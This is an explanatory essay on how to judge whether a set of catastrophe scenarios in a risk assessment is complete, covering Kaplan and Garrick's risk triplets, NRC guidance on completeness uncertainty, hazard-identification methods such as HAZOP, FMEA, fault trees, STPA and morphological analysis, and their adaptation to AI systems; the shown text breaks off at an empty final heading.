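# How to judge whether a set of catastrophe scenarios is complete enough

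## What a scenario set is and what completeness can mean

A catastrophe risk assessment is a study of how a system could cause very large harm and how likely that harm is. Engineers developed the modern method for nuclear power plants in the 1970s and early 1980s, and analysts now apply versions of it to dams, floods, nuclear waste storage and AI systems. Analysts start with hazards, which are sources of harm such as a river or a tank of chlorine, and work out scenarios from them. A scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a starting cause to a harmful outcome. For example, an earthquake cuts the power to a reactor, the backup generators fail to start, and the core overheats. The analysts estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would cause, then combine the results.

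The scenario set is the list of accidents that analysts work from. An accident missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk, so a dangerous plant with an incomplete list can appear as safe as a safe plant with a thorough one. A set is complete if it includes everything relevant to its purpose, and most of the difficulty is in defining "relevant".

### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made the list part of the definition of risk. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? One answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of answers:

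R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. Instead, they drew a curve by sorting the scenarios from least to most damaging and adding up the probabilities starting from the worst. The probability of suffering damage xᵢ or more is then Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N.

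Leaving out a scenario with damage x lowers that curve at every level of damage up to x. Omissions therefore always understate the risk, whereas errors in a hundred guessed probabilities partly cancel, because some guesses will be too high and others too low.

People who overlook a scenario don't feel less certain as a result. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said "of course not" and been quite sure of it.

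### The category for everything else

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of reactor accidents, had argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so they should not trust an analysis however carefully it was done. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is infinite but rejected the conclusion. They replied that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness cannot by itself favour one option over another. This is right, but it doesn't follow that the unlisted part is the same size for every option. A technology with a century of accidents behind it may well have fewer surprises left than a new one.

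They repair the formalism by first observing that the entries on the list are categories. "Pipe break", for example, stands for breaks of every size and position. The analyst can therefore add one more category, s_{N+1}, which by definition contains every scenario not otherwise on the list. This "other" category makes the set, in their words, "logically complete". The residual consists of the scenarios in this category and the risk they carry.

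They admitted that this looks like a logical trick but claimed that it is a little more than one, because it turns the worry about things nobody has thought of into the question of what probability to assign to s_{N+1}. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to answer that question. The evidence is that nothing in the category has happened yet.

A record with no unlisted accidents is strong evidence against frequent surprises but weak evidence against rare ones, and most catastrophes are rare. Suppose unlisted accidents occur at a constant average rate of φ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−φT). If the rate were one per century, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 years of plant operation would be about 0.00005, so a clean record practically rules that rate out. If the rate were one per 10,000 years, the chance would be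 0.90, so a clean record barely counts against it.

Kaplan and Garrick observe that the number of past events in the "other" category is always zero, since any such event would have gone onto the list once it happened. They treat this zero like any other evidence. But an industry that has had ten surprises and listed them all afterwards has the same zero as an industry that has had none. The history of surprises is surely relevant to how many are still to come, and this way of counting leaves it out.

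The third member of the triplet, damage, is even harder to estimate. To place s_{N+1} on the risk curve, the analyst needs a damage x_{N+1}, but the fact that no such scenario has occurred gives no information about how bad one would be. No one can design a safeguard against "other", train operators for it or look for its early signs. Adding the category makes the list logically complete, but the analyst learns nothing about what the category contains.

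### Three senses of completeness

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, an address to the Society for Risk Analysis, Kaplan (1997) wrote the set of triplets with a subscript c for "complete" and explained that the analyst wants "all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones". Including every possible scenario is a stricter standard than including every important one, and regulators commonly apply a third standard.

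A set has exhaustive completeness if it contains every scenario. It has representative completeness if it contains at least one example of every important type of scenario. It has decision completeness if the scenarios it lacks are together too small to change the decision the assessment is for.

An imaginary riverside town has a flood plan with six scenarios. For each scenario, the planner has estimated the yearly probability that it floods the hospital by the river and the yearly probability that it floods the fire station on the hill. The scenarios are mutually exclusive, so each building's probabilities can be added.

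| Scenario | Hospital | Fire station basement |
|---|---|---|
| Spring snowmelt swells the river | 0.6% | 0 |
| Long autumn rain swells the river | 0.5% | 0 |
| Cloudburst overwhelms the drains | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Storm surge comes up the estuary | 0.2% | 0 |
| Ice jam backs up the river | 0.1% | 0 |
| Upstream dam fails | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The plan is not exhaustive. "Spring snowmelt" alone covers endless combinations of depth, duration and breach, and no finite list of specific floods could hold them all. (Adding an "other" row would make the plan exhaustive by definition, and would improve it in neither of the other two senses.)

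Whether the plan is representative depends on which types of flood one recognises. If the planner sorts floods by where the water comes from, and recognises rivers, rain, the sea and failed structures, then the plan includes every type. A hydrologist would say it lacks groundwater, which can rise through a basement floor after a wet winter without crossing the surface.

The council will move the hospital if the yearly chance of flooding there exceeds 1%. The total is already 1.9%, and an omitted scenario can only add to it, so the plan is complete for this decision even though it leaves out a whole type of flood. The council will also keep the emergency radio in the fire station basement as long as the chance of water there stays below 0.5%. The plan's six rows put that chance at 0.3%, but if groundwater adds 0.4%, the true figure is 0.7% and the radio is in the wrong place. The six rows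 are then not complete enough for the radio decision, and they also won't be enough for the hospital once the council has to choose a new site for it.

A representative list can also leave out a scenario that the decision depends on. With groundwater added, a flood plan may include every source of water, but the planners still haven't considered a storm surge arriving while the river is already high. That combination might affect how tall the embankment needs to be.

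People who use the word "complete" do not always say which sense they mean. In the assessment of nuclear waste repositories, the usual term is "comprehensiveness". Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, found no consensus on how to interpret that term.

### Coverage

The disagreement between the planner and the hydrologist is a general one. In *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) noticed that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. This was awkward for the 1981 definition, because if risk is the set of triplets, two competent teams with different lists have found different risks in the same plant. Kaplan and his colleagues therefore removed the analyst's list from the definition and treated it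 as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios, which belongs to the problem and does not depend on the method.

The change explains how a list can fall short, but nobody can measure the shortfall because nobody has the true set to compare the list with. An analyst can instead measure coverage, the share of a stated reference set that the list contains. The reference set might be a grid of flood types, another team's list, or the accidents of the following twenty years. The town's plan covers all four of the planner's types, or 100%, and four of the hydrologist's five, or 80%. Neither percentage measures completeness, and a coverage figure can't be interpreted without knowing its reference set.

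Reference sets also go out of date. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, describes a risk analysis as resting on a cross-section of the knowledge that eventually proves relevant, the part available when analysts do the work. A list that covers everything known in one year can therefore omit scenarios that are widely known ten years later.

### Completeness uncertainty

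The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had to turn these ideas into procedure. Plant owners who want to change something about a plant submit a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear industry's version of the scenario method. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the Commission, divides the analyst's lack of knowledge into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises where experts have several defensible ways to represent something and don't agree on which is right, such as how a coolant pump's seals behave once they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that are not in the model.

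They then split completeness uncertainty into known and unknown omissions. For example, a plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have knowingly left out accidents during shutdown or fires started by an earthquake, because they judged the contribution negligible or lacked the resources. Unknown omissions are failures that nobody has recognised could happen.

For known omissions, the guidance in effect applies decision completeness, treating a missing item as significant if considering it could affect the decision. An analyst can show that an item is insignificant by bounding it, which means assuming its worst credible outcome and an upper limit on its frequency. If the decision stays the same under those assumptions, the item can be left out. However, the bound has to cover the whole category. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a PRA that omits pipe-break accidents.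 Analyzing only breaks 8 to 24 inches across would not bound the missing risk, since a smaller or larger break might be worse.

Numerical limits also apply. An analyst may drop an accident sequence that contributes less than 1% of the core damage frequency from its hazard, as long as all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5%. The second limit prevents an analyst from discarding a large scenario by splitting it into small pieces. But both percentages are shares of a calculated total that leaves out accidents nobody has imagined.

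Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that bounding cannot cover those accidents either, because it works only for omissions the analyst knows about. For the rest, they point to other protections, such as safety margins. A plant owner can therefore demonstrate decision completeness only for the known part of the residual. For the unknown part, the regulator asks that the plant have some safety margin.

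Whether known omissions or unimagined scenarios matter more is open to dispute. In a conference address, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others. Analysts know how to make more complete assessments, he said, but "we just choose not to do them", because the regulations don't require it and too many decision makers think compliance is enough. He put less blame on the limits of imagination. Among the things he wanted added were land contamination, accidents that involve several reactors on one site, sabotage, and the steps operators take to recover from a severe accident, all of which are known omissions. This is the judgement of one practitioner, though one with some sixty years in the field, and it suggests that more money and stricter requirements would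 fix a good deal of incompleteness. It is weak evidence about new technologies, where analysts have had far less time to learn what they are leaving out.

### Searching and auditing

Kaplan described finding scenarios as part science and a large part art. Judging whether a list has enough of them is a different task.

If a team searches for missing scenarios and finds some, the list improves. If it finds none, the result is hard to interpret, because the list may be good or the team may have been tired, badly briefed, or trained in the same school as the people who wrote the list. The list can fail such a search only if someone has decided beforehand how many new scenarios, or how serious a new scenario, would count as failure.

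An auditor has to name a reference set or a decision, state what result would mean that the list is inadequate, and be prepared to report that result. The NRC's reviewers work roughly this way. They compare the scope of a PRA with the scope that the decision requires, and will likely reject the application if an item is missing and the owner hasn't justified leaving it out. For studies of waste repositories, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, judge comprehensiveness "not achieved" when the bounds on the estimated risk fall on both sides of the safety limit.

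The NRC's test is effective, but only for hazards and operating conditions that its staff already know to ask about. To learn something about the rest, an auditor can test a search on omissions she already knows about. She removes a few established scenarios from the list, called seeded omissions, and asks a team that has never seen them to search the system for scenarios. If the team finds none of them, its report that it found nothing new is very weak evidence that the list is complete.

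## Structured hazard identification

A team that searches for scenarios by asking "what could go wrong here?" tends to stop when people run out of ideas. Structured methods replace that question with many smaller ones, which analysts generate by rule from a drawing or description of the system. In each method, analysts divide the system into parts and ask the same questions about every part, so an auditor can at least check whether they asked them all.

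### Guide words

Engineers in the chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. Teikari (2014) describes the usual procedure in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*. At least four people meet, usually over several weeks, with a drawing of the plant and a leader who knows the method. They agree on what each section of the plant should do. Then they combine guide words, such as "no" or "more", with parameters, such as flow or pressure, to form deviations such as "no flow". The team works out the consequences of each deviation. If these include an accident, the team looks for every possible cause, checks which safeguards exist and recommends new ones where those are too weak.

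Imagine a small plant with three sections: a storage tank, a pipe with a pump in it, and a reactor vessel. The team picks four parameters (flow, pressure, temperature and level) and uses seven common guide words. That gives 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 prompts. Seven of them concern the flow through the pipe:

| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing flows | The pump has stopped |
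| More | Too much flows | A control valve has stuck open |
| Less | Too little flows | Dirt has partly blocked a filter |
| As well as | Something extra flows too | Water is leaking in from a cooler |
| Part of | An ingredient is missing | An operator forgot to add it to the tank |
| Reverse | Liquid flows back to the tank | Pressure in the reactor exceeds the pump's |
| Other than | A different liquid flows | A driver filled the tank with the wrong chemical |

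Some of the other 77 prompts make no sense ("reverse temperature", for instance), and the team can cross them out. But the team can work through every prompt and still end up with an incomplete list. Under "no flow", it might write down a stopped pump and a closed valve but miss an empty tank.

*Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten offshore operating companies by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, makes the same point. Even when a HAZOP covers a highly complete set of deviations, the team may fail to recognise a cause or consequence of one of them. The paper adds that some guide words are catch-alls, which are hard to consider fully. "Other than", which appears in 12 of the 84 prompts, is surely one of these. Like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, it covers every possibility without suggesting a specific one.

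The method gives the team several chances to find the same accident. If a pump stops, flow in the pipe stops and the level in the reactor falls, so someone who misses the failure at one prompt may catch it at another. But this repetition is tedious, and Rushton and colleagues warn that tedium can make people less interested in proposing causes.

The 84 prompts also take deviations one at a time. They make 3,486 possible pairs, which is more than any team would review. No prompt covers events outside the drawing, such as a river flood, a fire at the factory next door, or a manager halving the maintenance staff. An alert engineer may think of the flood when the team reaches "no flow", because floodwater would stop the pump, but she would be relying on her own alertness rather than the guide word. Even inside the drawing, coverage depends on which parameters the team chose. Adding chemical composition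 as a fifth parameter would have produced 21 more prompts.

Engineers have to rewrite the prompts when they move the method to a new kind of system. Teikari describes a Korean project to analyse the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. A computer program has no temperature or pressure, so the engineers used 20 questions about software, such as what would happen if a sensor reading were within its physical range but wrong. They applied these to 19 software modules, which makes 380 questions about a single hazard, the failure to send a shutdown signal. The engineers chose the questions carefully, but the analysis still depended on their judgement about what to ask.

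### Failure modes and trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1950s, starts from a list of components. For each component, analysts write down the ways it can fail, called failure modes. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick closed or leak. They then trace the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, look for its causes and decide what to change.

The worksheet has a row for every component, but the row may not list every failure mode, and Teikari criticises the method for giving no guidance on how to find them. An analyst can consult maintenance records and the manufacturer's instructions for a valve, but the failure modes of software are generally unknown. The worksheet also has no row for an accident in which every component works as its designers intended.

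A fault tree traces a single bad outcome, the "top event", back to its possible causes. In Teikari's example, a tank needs water for four hours. Either of two pumps can supply enough, so the top event, too little water, occurs only if both fail. Each pump has four possible causes of failure, any one of which is enough. The smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event are called minimal cut sets. Here each consists of one cause from each pump, so there are 4 × 4 = 16.

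Suppose each cause has a probability of 1% and all are independent. Each pump then fails with a probability of about 3.9%, and both fail with a probability of about 0.16%. But suppose the pumps also share an electricity supply, which the analyst left out of the tree, assuming that power is always available. If the supply fails with a probability of 1%, the chance of too little water rises to about 1.15%, more than seven times the calculated figure. The omitted cut set adds more to the probability of failure than the 16 in the tree combined, and more accurate pump data would not have revealed it.

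An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. With an alarm, an operator and an emergency pump, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, some of which end in an accident. Nuclear analysts often use fault trees to estimate how likely the safeguard is to fail at each branch.

Fault trees and event trees both need an analyst to supply the starting point. Fault tree analysis offers no guidance on which top events to study, as Teikari notes, and an analyst can begin an event tree only after thinking of an initiating event, such as a broken pipe. Both methods are good for tracing the causes or consequences of a known hazard, but analysts don't draw trees for hazards they haven't identified.

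### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which came out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work in 2002, divides a system by who or what controls what. It is based on the premise that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even when no component has failed.

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applies STPA to a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. The system adds water to a pool of spent fuel if the main cooling stops and the pool begins to boil. STPA has four steps.

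First, the analyst defines the loss to avoid, here melted fuel, and the states of the system that could lead directly to it. Koivisto named two: the water falls to the top of the fuel, or something clogs the fuel's cooling channels. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of control and feedback. At Loviisa, a shift supervisor instructs a field operator, who opens valves by hand, while gauges send the water level back to the control room.

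In the third step, the analyst takes each control action in the diagram and asks about four ways in which it could be unsafe. One of the actions was the field operator's job of opening valves to connect the water supply:

| Way a control action can be unsafe | Result for connecting the water |
|---|---|
| Nobody does it | The operator connects no water source |
| Someone does it, and doing it is dangerous | None found |
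| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator connects the wrong source |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The operator doesn't open the valves fully |

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why these things would happen. The operator might find a valve stuck, or be unable to reach it because of flooding or radiation. He might follow the wrong procedure and draw water from an empty tank. The analyst also looks for cases where the right action fails. At Loviisa, the operator could connect everything correctly with air still in the line. Nobody could reach the valve that lets the air out during a severe accident, so the pump would destroy itself.

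The four questions resemble guide words, and analysts have to stretch them in the same way. Koivisto put connecting the wrong source in the third row, although it is hardly a matter of timing. The diagram also limits the search, much as the plant drawing limits a HAZOP. It can include managers, regulators and maintenance contractors, whom a drawing of pipes leaves out, but the analyst has to add them, and Koivisto's diagram stops at the control room.

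### How much the older methods find

For decades engineers relied on these methods without knowing much about how many scenarios the methods missed. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) argued that critics had no sound basis for calling such analyses incomplete, because hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically. That lack of evaluation also meant that defenders of the methods had no sound basis for their position.

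*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) tested the methods against real incidents. Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from an accident data bank. They then judged which of the contributing causes each method would have identified if analysts had applied it to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP; FMEA; action error analysis, which examines the mistakes operators can make; and the management oversight and risk tree, which extends the search to the organisation.

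Overall, the methods would have identified a little over half of the contributors (a score of 0.55). They did best on the physical plant (0.66), worse on human action (0.49) and worst on management and information (0.33). Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The methods tended to identify management problems only in general terms and seldom found the specific failing behind the incident.

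These scores are for individual contributors, and a scenario usually has several. If an accident had three contributors and the methods found each independently with a probability of 0.55, they would find all three 17% of the time and at least one 91% of the time. Finding one may be enough if fixing it would prevent the accident. So a score of 0.55 doesn't mean that the methods would have failed to anticipate half of all accidents.

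The score may also be too high, because it is easier to say that a method would have found a cause when you already know the cause. It could be too low if the seven plants had already used these methods. Engineers would then have fixed many of the hazards the methods found, so the incidents would come disproportionately from hazards the methods missed.

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, examined more directly how complete a risk analysis procedure was in practice, while a chemical plant was under construction and then in operation. Taylor wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and "which remain uninvestigated". This standard is more modest than finding every hazard, and an auditor can check it. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes an analysis carried out at several stages of a unit's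 design and construction. Repeating the search makes sense because the finished plant may differ from the first drawing.

Later work hasn't found a much better figure. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reviews studies that checked, after an incident, whether analysts had predicted the scenario. It reports that these studies commonly find that analysts predicted only half of the important scenarios. The review may well include the Finnish study, so the two results may not be independent. The studies also check predictions only against accidents that have happened, so most of the rarest catastrophes are missing.

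### Whether poor execution explains the misses

Some practitioners blame the way companies use HAZOP. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of these studies, claims that a good one finds nearly all major accident scenarios, provided that the leader is competent, the team is expert, the drawings and procedures are up to date, and somebody understands the chemistry. Above all, the team must separately analyse start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. According to the Institute, 70–80% of major accidents happen during these non-routine operations, and more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited don't cover them properly.

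If those figures are right, a team that considers only steady operation in its HAZOP could anticipate at most 20–30% of major accidents, however well it did the work. Rushton and colleagues provide some independent support. The operators they surveyed differed in how far they addressed start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and they judged some of the operators' procedures deficient. Suokas and Pyy's difficulty with maintenance errors also offers some support.

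However, Suokas and Pyy's score of 0.55 was their judgment of what the methods would find in a plant-wide analysis, so a distracted team or an outdated drawing at one of the seven plants can't have lowered it. In the Institute's own trials, two equally expert teams studied the same unit, and each missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. That figure leaves out any scenario that both teams missed. The Institute, which sells HAZOPs, describes the trials only briefly.

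A deeper problem is that almost no counterexample could refute the defence. The Institute concedes that some spectacular accidents happened because nobody at the site knew what a chemical reaction could do. In the cases it investigated, it traces this ignorance to the company's system for gathering safety information, so the ignorance counts as poor execution. But if every gap in knowledge counts as poor execution, the claim that good execution finds nearly everything is almost true by definition. By contrast, Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018), from another consultancy, lists technical constraints of the methods themselves as a separate cause of incompleteness, alongside team behaviour and weak quality control.

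In a fair test, an outsider would certify which studies met the conditions before any accident happened, then count the later accidents missed by the studies that met them and by those that didn't. Poor records would make this test difficult. Rushton and colleagues found that some companies recorded only the deviations that led to action. When a deviation is missing from such a record, an auditor can't tell whether the team considered it and found no danger or never discussed it.

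The defence is still useful advice for a chemical plant, since studying start-up is much easier than making people more imaginative. It's less reassuring for a new technology, because one of the Institute's conditions is a good understanding of the process, which the designers may not have yet.

### Comparisons with STPA

The *STPA Primer*, written by the method's developers, claims that the causes STPA identifies are "a superset of those identified by other techniques". If so, a team using STPA would find every cause that a HAZOP or FMEA team would find, and more.

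The best-known evidence comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the American electricity industry. EPRI compared fault trees, event trees, HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a few other methods on a real reactor design. An accident had happened at a plant of that design, unknown to the analysts, so it worked like a seeded omission. Only STPA found a scenario for it. However, Teikari takes the account from the *STPA Primer*, and with only one accident, a difference between methods may be a difference between the people who used them. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), a set of slides for the NRC, also reports a blind test, on the flow control of a reactor's emergency cooling system. STPA again identified the problem, which operating experience had revealed without any component failing.

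The NRC then sponsored a larger exercise, described in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021). Thomas taught the method to 59 staff members, some of them summer hires. In one seminar, participants worked alone on a real control system. In later workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight people analysed two more. Nobody told the participants that each system had real flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to actual events. All the groups found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

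This shows that beginners can learn the method quickly and find flaws with it. It is much weaker evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives, because no group spent the same hours on the same systems with HAZOP or FMEA. The standard techniques had also already missed flaws in every system chosen, so they were bound to look worse, and a fresh group using any method might have done better. Thomas, who ran the investigation, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

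Koivisto's study at Loviisa is less favorable to STPA. The plant's existing risk model had 40 failure modes from an FMEA of 27 components, plus four operator errors from a separate human reliability analysis. STPA found all 44 and described the operator errors in more detail. This fits the superset claim, though Koivisto doesn't say that the analysis was done without reference to the existing model. Koivisto nevertheless concludes that the method offered little benefit for the extra time it took. This may be because the system studied is simple and has no automatic control, whereas STPA's advocates recommend it chiefly for software and complicated interactions.

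Teikari reports two further comparisons. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, a student using STPA found more hazards in a shutdown system than an earlier FMEA had, but none of the additional hazards was particularly significant. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, a team that included Leveson found every cause listed in the existing fault trees and some new ones, such as delayed commands. The number of hazards found is a weak measure in any case. Koivisto points out that the number of scenarios STPA produces depends heavily on how many similar causes the analyst groups together.

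These studies make a reasonable case for using STPA alongside the older methods on systems with a lot of software, but they don't show what proportion of accidents STPA would miss. NRC staff worried about this gap and described a hypothetical applicant whose safety argument rests largely on the claim that STPA has identified all significant hazards. They said the agency lacked criteria specific enough to judge the results or the competence of the people who produced them.

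### Adapting the methods to AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. Both methods assume that parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure, but software flaws are systematic and remain until someone changes the design. Khlaaf proposes that developers first specify an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as the roads, weather and speeds for a car. Without one, Khlaaf argues, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess.

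A boundary makes the search manageable, but people may use the system outside it. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise existing safety arguments for letting assessors choose a conveniently narrow context and so ignore the risks beyond it. They want to keep the whole of society in scope. They also accept that the usual decomposition fails, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Unlike a conventional component such as a pump, an AI system may also discover ways to fail that its designers never anticipated.

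Their framework therefore divides the system by its properties, or "aspects", instead of its components. The aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's tools and surroundings allow it to do) and impact domains (where harm would fall). According to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), assessors ask how each aspect could act as a bottleneck, how aspects interact, and what hazards arise from the system's competence as well as its incompetence.

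For example, a model might have programming skills, knowledge of industrial controls, and access to a power company's network. The access is a bottleneck, since the model couldn't reach the equipment without it. Under competence, assessors would consider an attacker who uses the model to shut down a substation. Under incompetence, they would consider an engineer who asks the model for a routine update and gets a wrong setting.

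From there the assessors trace paths between the system's aspects and harm in society, working forwards from the aspects, much like an event tree, and backwards from the harm, much like a fault tree. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that the taxonomy provides "systematic hazard coverage". This is believable if coverage means what it means for the 84 prompts in a HAZOP, that assessors can go through every category and show that they did. But only a few physical quantities matter in a pipe, and each can deviate in only so many ways, whereas there is no comparable list of everything an AI system might be able to do. A capability that nobody has thought to include therefore gets no prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe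 the procedure more accurately as sampling hazards adjacent to the aspects. A sample might achieve representative completeness if the categories are good, but it can't be exhaustive.

Someone could measure how well the taxonomy works by repeating the Finnish study with AI incidents. Assessors who hadn't heard of the incidents would apply the taxonomy to the systems involved, and a second group would count how many of the contributing causes the assessors identified. This would improve on the original study, in which the evaluators knew what had happened.

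Researchers could test hazard-identification software in the same way. Park and colleagues are working on a program that reads a digital plant drawing and fills in part of the worksheet before the team meets. A language model could go further and propose causes and consequences itself. Researchers would need to test it on incidents that became public after it was trained, because otherwise a model that named the right cause might just be reproducing the accident report from its training data.

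## Morphological analysis

A HAZOP takes deviations one at a time, so the team can overlook an accident that requires two of them together. Morphological analysis starts from the combinations. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it in the late 1940s and applied it to subjects including rocket engines and the law of space travel. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) reports that Zwicky called it "totality research" because he wanted to derive every solution to a problem without prejudging any. The method has since spread widely, and *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) draws examples from some 80 published articles on topics from engineering design to creative writing.

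The analyst first chooses the parameters of the problem, meaning the features that can vary, and lists the values each one can take. She then forms every combination that has one value from each parameter. For the riverside town, the grid might look like this:

| Source of water | Season | Warning | Electricity | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | Spring | None | On everywhere | All open |
| Rain | Summer | A few hours | Off by the river | Bridge closed |
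| Sea | Autumn | A day | Off across the town | Hill road closed |
| Failed structure | Winter | A week | Off across the region | All closed |

One combination is a flood from the sea in winter, with a day's warning, while the electricity is off across the town and the bridge is closed. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. A planner working from memory would think of very few of them. However, some make no sense, and there are too many for a council to read.

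### Removing inconsistent pairs

Zwicky reduced the number of combinations by looking for contradictions. Ritchey, who worked at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, calls this step cross-consistency assessment and does it with software. The analysts check whether two values at a time could occur together, and never judge whole combinations.

Five parameters with four values each form ten pairs, and each pair of parameters has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the planner makes 160 judgements. Each pair of values appears in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, one for each setting of the other three parameters. Ruling out that pair eliminates all 64. A sixth parameter with four values would quadruple the combinations to 4,096 but add only 80 judgements. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, estimates that a grid of 100,000 combinations needs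 no more than a few hundred judgements.

In most of his models, between 1% and 10% of the combinations remain. To reach that range in the town's grid, the planner would have to rule out roughly a quarter of the pairs. If she ruled out four of the 16 pairs in every block, and those pairs were randomly distributed, about 58 combinations (5.6%) would remain on average.

Ritchey accepts three grounds for ruling out a pair. The first is logical contradiction. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, a policy of equal shelter quality for everyone contradicted one of building only in the largest cities. The second is conflict with what people know about the world, which rules out pairs such as "earthquake" and "prevent the hazard from occurring". The third is normative. When Ritchey's group modelled how prepared Swedish rescue services were for chemical accidents, fire chiefs ruled out giving specialised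 equipment to crews not trained to use it.

These grounds work well for planning a policy, but two of them, the normative and the empirical, can exclude real dangers from a search for catastrophes. The fire chiefs said that equipping untrained crews was entirely possible, just bad policy, and such mismatches had already caused problems. A risk analyst who crossed out that pair would therefore miss something that happens. Ritchey does insist that analysts keep normative judgements separate from the others, but his empirical ground also lets them exclude pairs that are merely "highly improbable", as most catastrophes are.

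Suppose the town's planner rules out floods that come from the sea without warning, because forecasters can see a storm surge coming days ahead. This removes 64 combinations, including every one that could describe a tsunami from a nearby earthquake. Ritchey warns that beginners tend to find incompatibilities everywhere, and he tells analysts to write down the reason for each exclusion as they make it. He has also given identical grids to different groups and compared their judgements. An auditor could see from the written reason that the planner had only storms in mind, and could give the same grid to a second group, which might not make the same exclusion.

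The method also does less to shorten a list of scenarios when the future is more uncertain. Ritchey notes that scenario models of the distant future often keep a large share of their combinations because nobody can confidently rule out many of them.

### Coverage of a grid

An auditor can use the finished grid to check a list of scenarios that somebody else wrote. One measure is pair coverage, the share of the permitted pairs that appear in at least one scenario on the list. Each scenario in the town's grid contains ten pairs, so a plan with five scenarios covers at most 50 of the 160 permitted pairs, or 31%. Sixteen well-chosen scenarios can cover all 160, with each pair appearing exactly once.

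A smaller grid shows how this is possible. It has three parameters with two values each, which makes 12 pairs:

| Scenario | Source | Time | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | River | Day | On |
| 2 | River | Night | Off |
| 3 | Sea | Day | Off |
| 4 | Sea | Night | On |

Each scenario contains three pairs, and the four together contain all 12. But the list leaves out a flood from the sea at night with the electricity off, which may well be the worst of the eight combinations. Full pair coverage means only that each pair of values appears in at least one scenario. The town's larger grid has 640 combinations of three values, and the 16 scenarios include 160 of them, a quarter.

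The percentage also depends on what the planner has crossed out. If her five scenarios contain 50 of 160 pairs and she then rules out 60 of the pairs they lack, the same five scenarios contain 50 of 100. Her coverage has risen from 31% to 50% without anyone thinking of a new flood. An auditor who accepts the percentage therefore has to check the exclusions too. (Exclusions can also spoil the set of 16, since any scenario that contains a ruled-out pair needs replacing, and the replacements may bring the total above 16.)

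### The missing parameter

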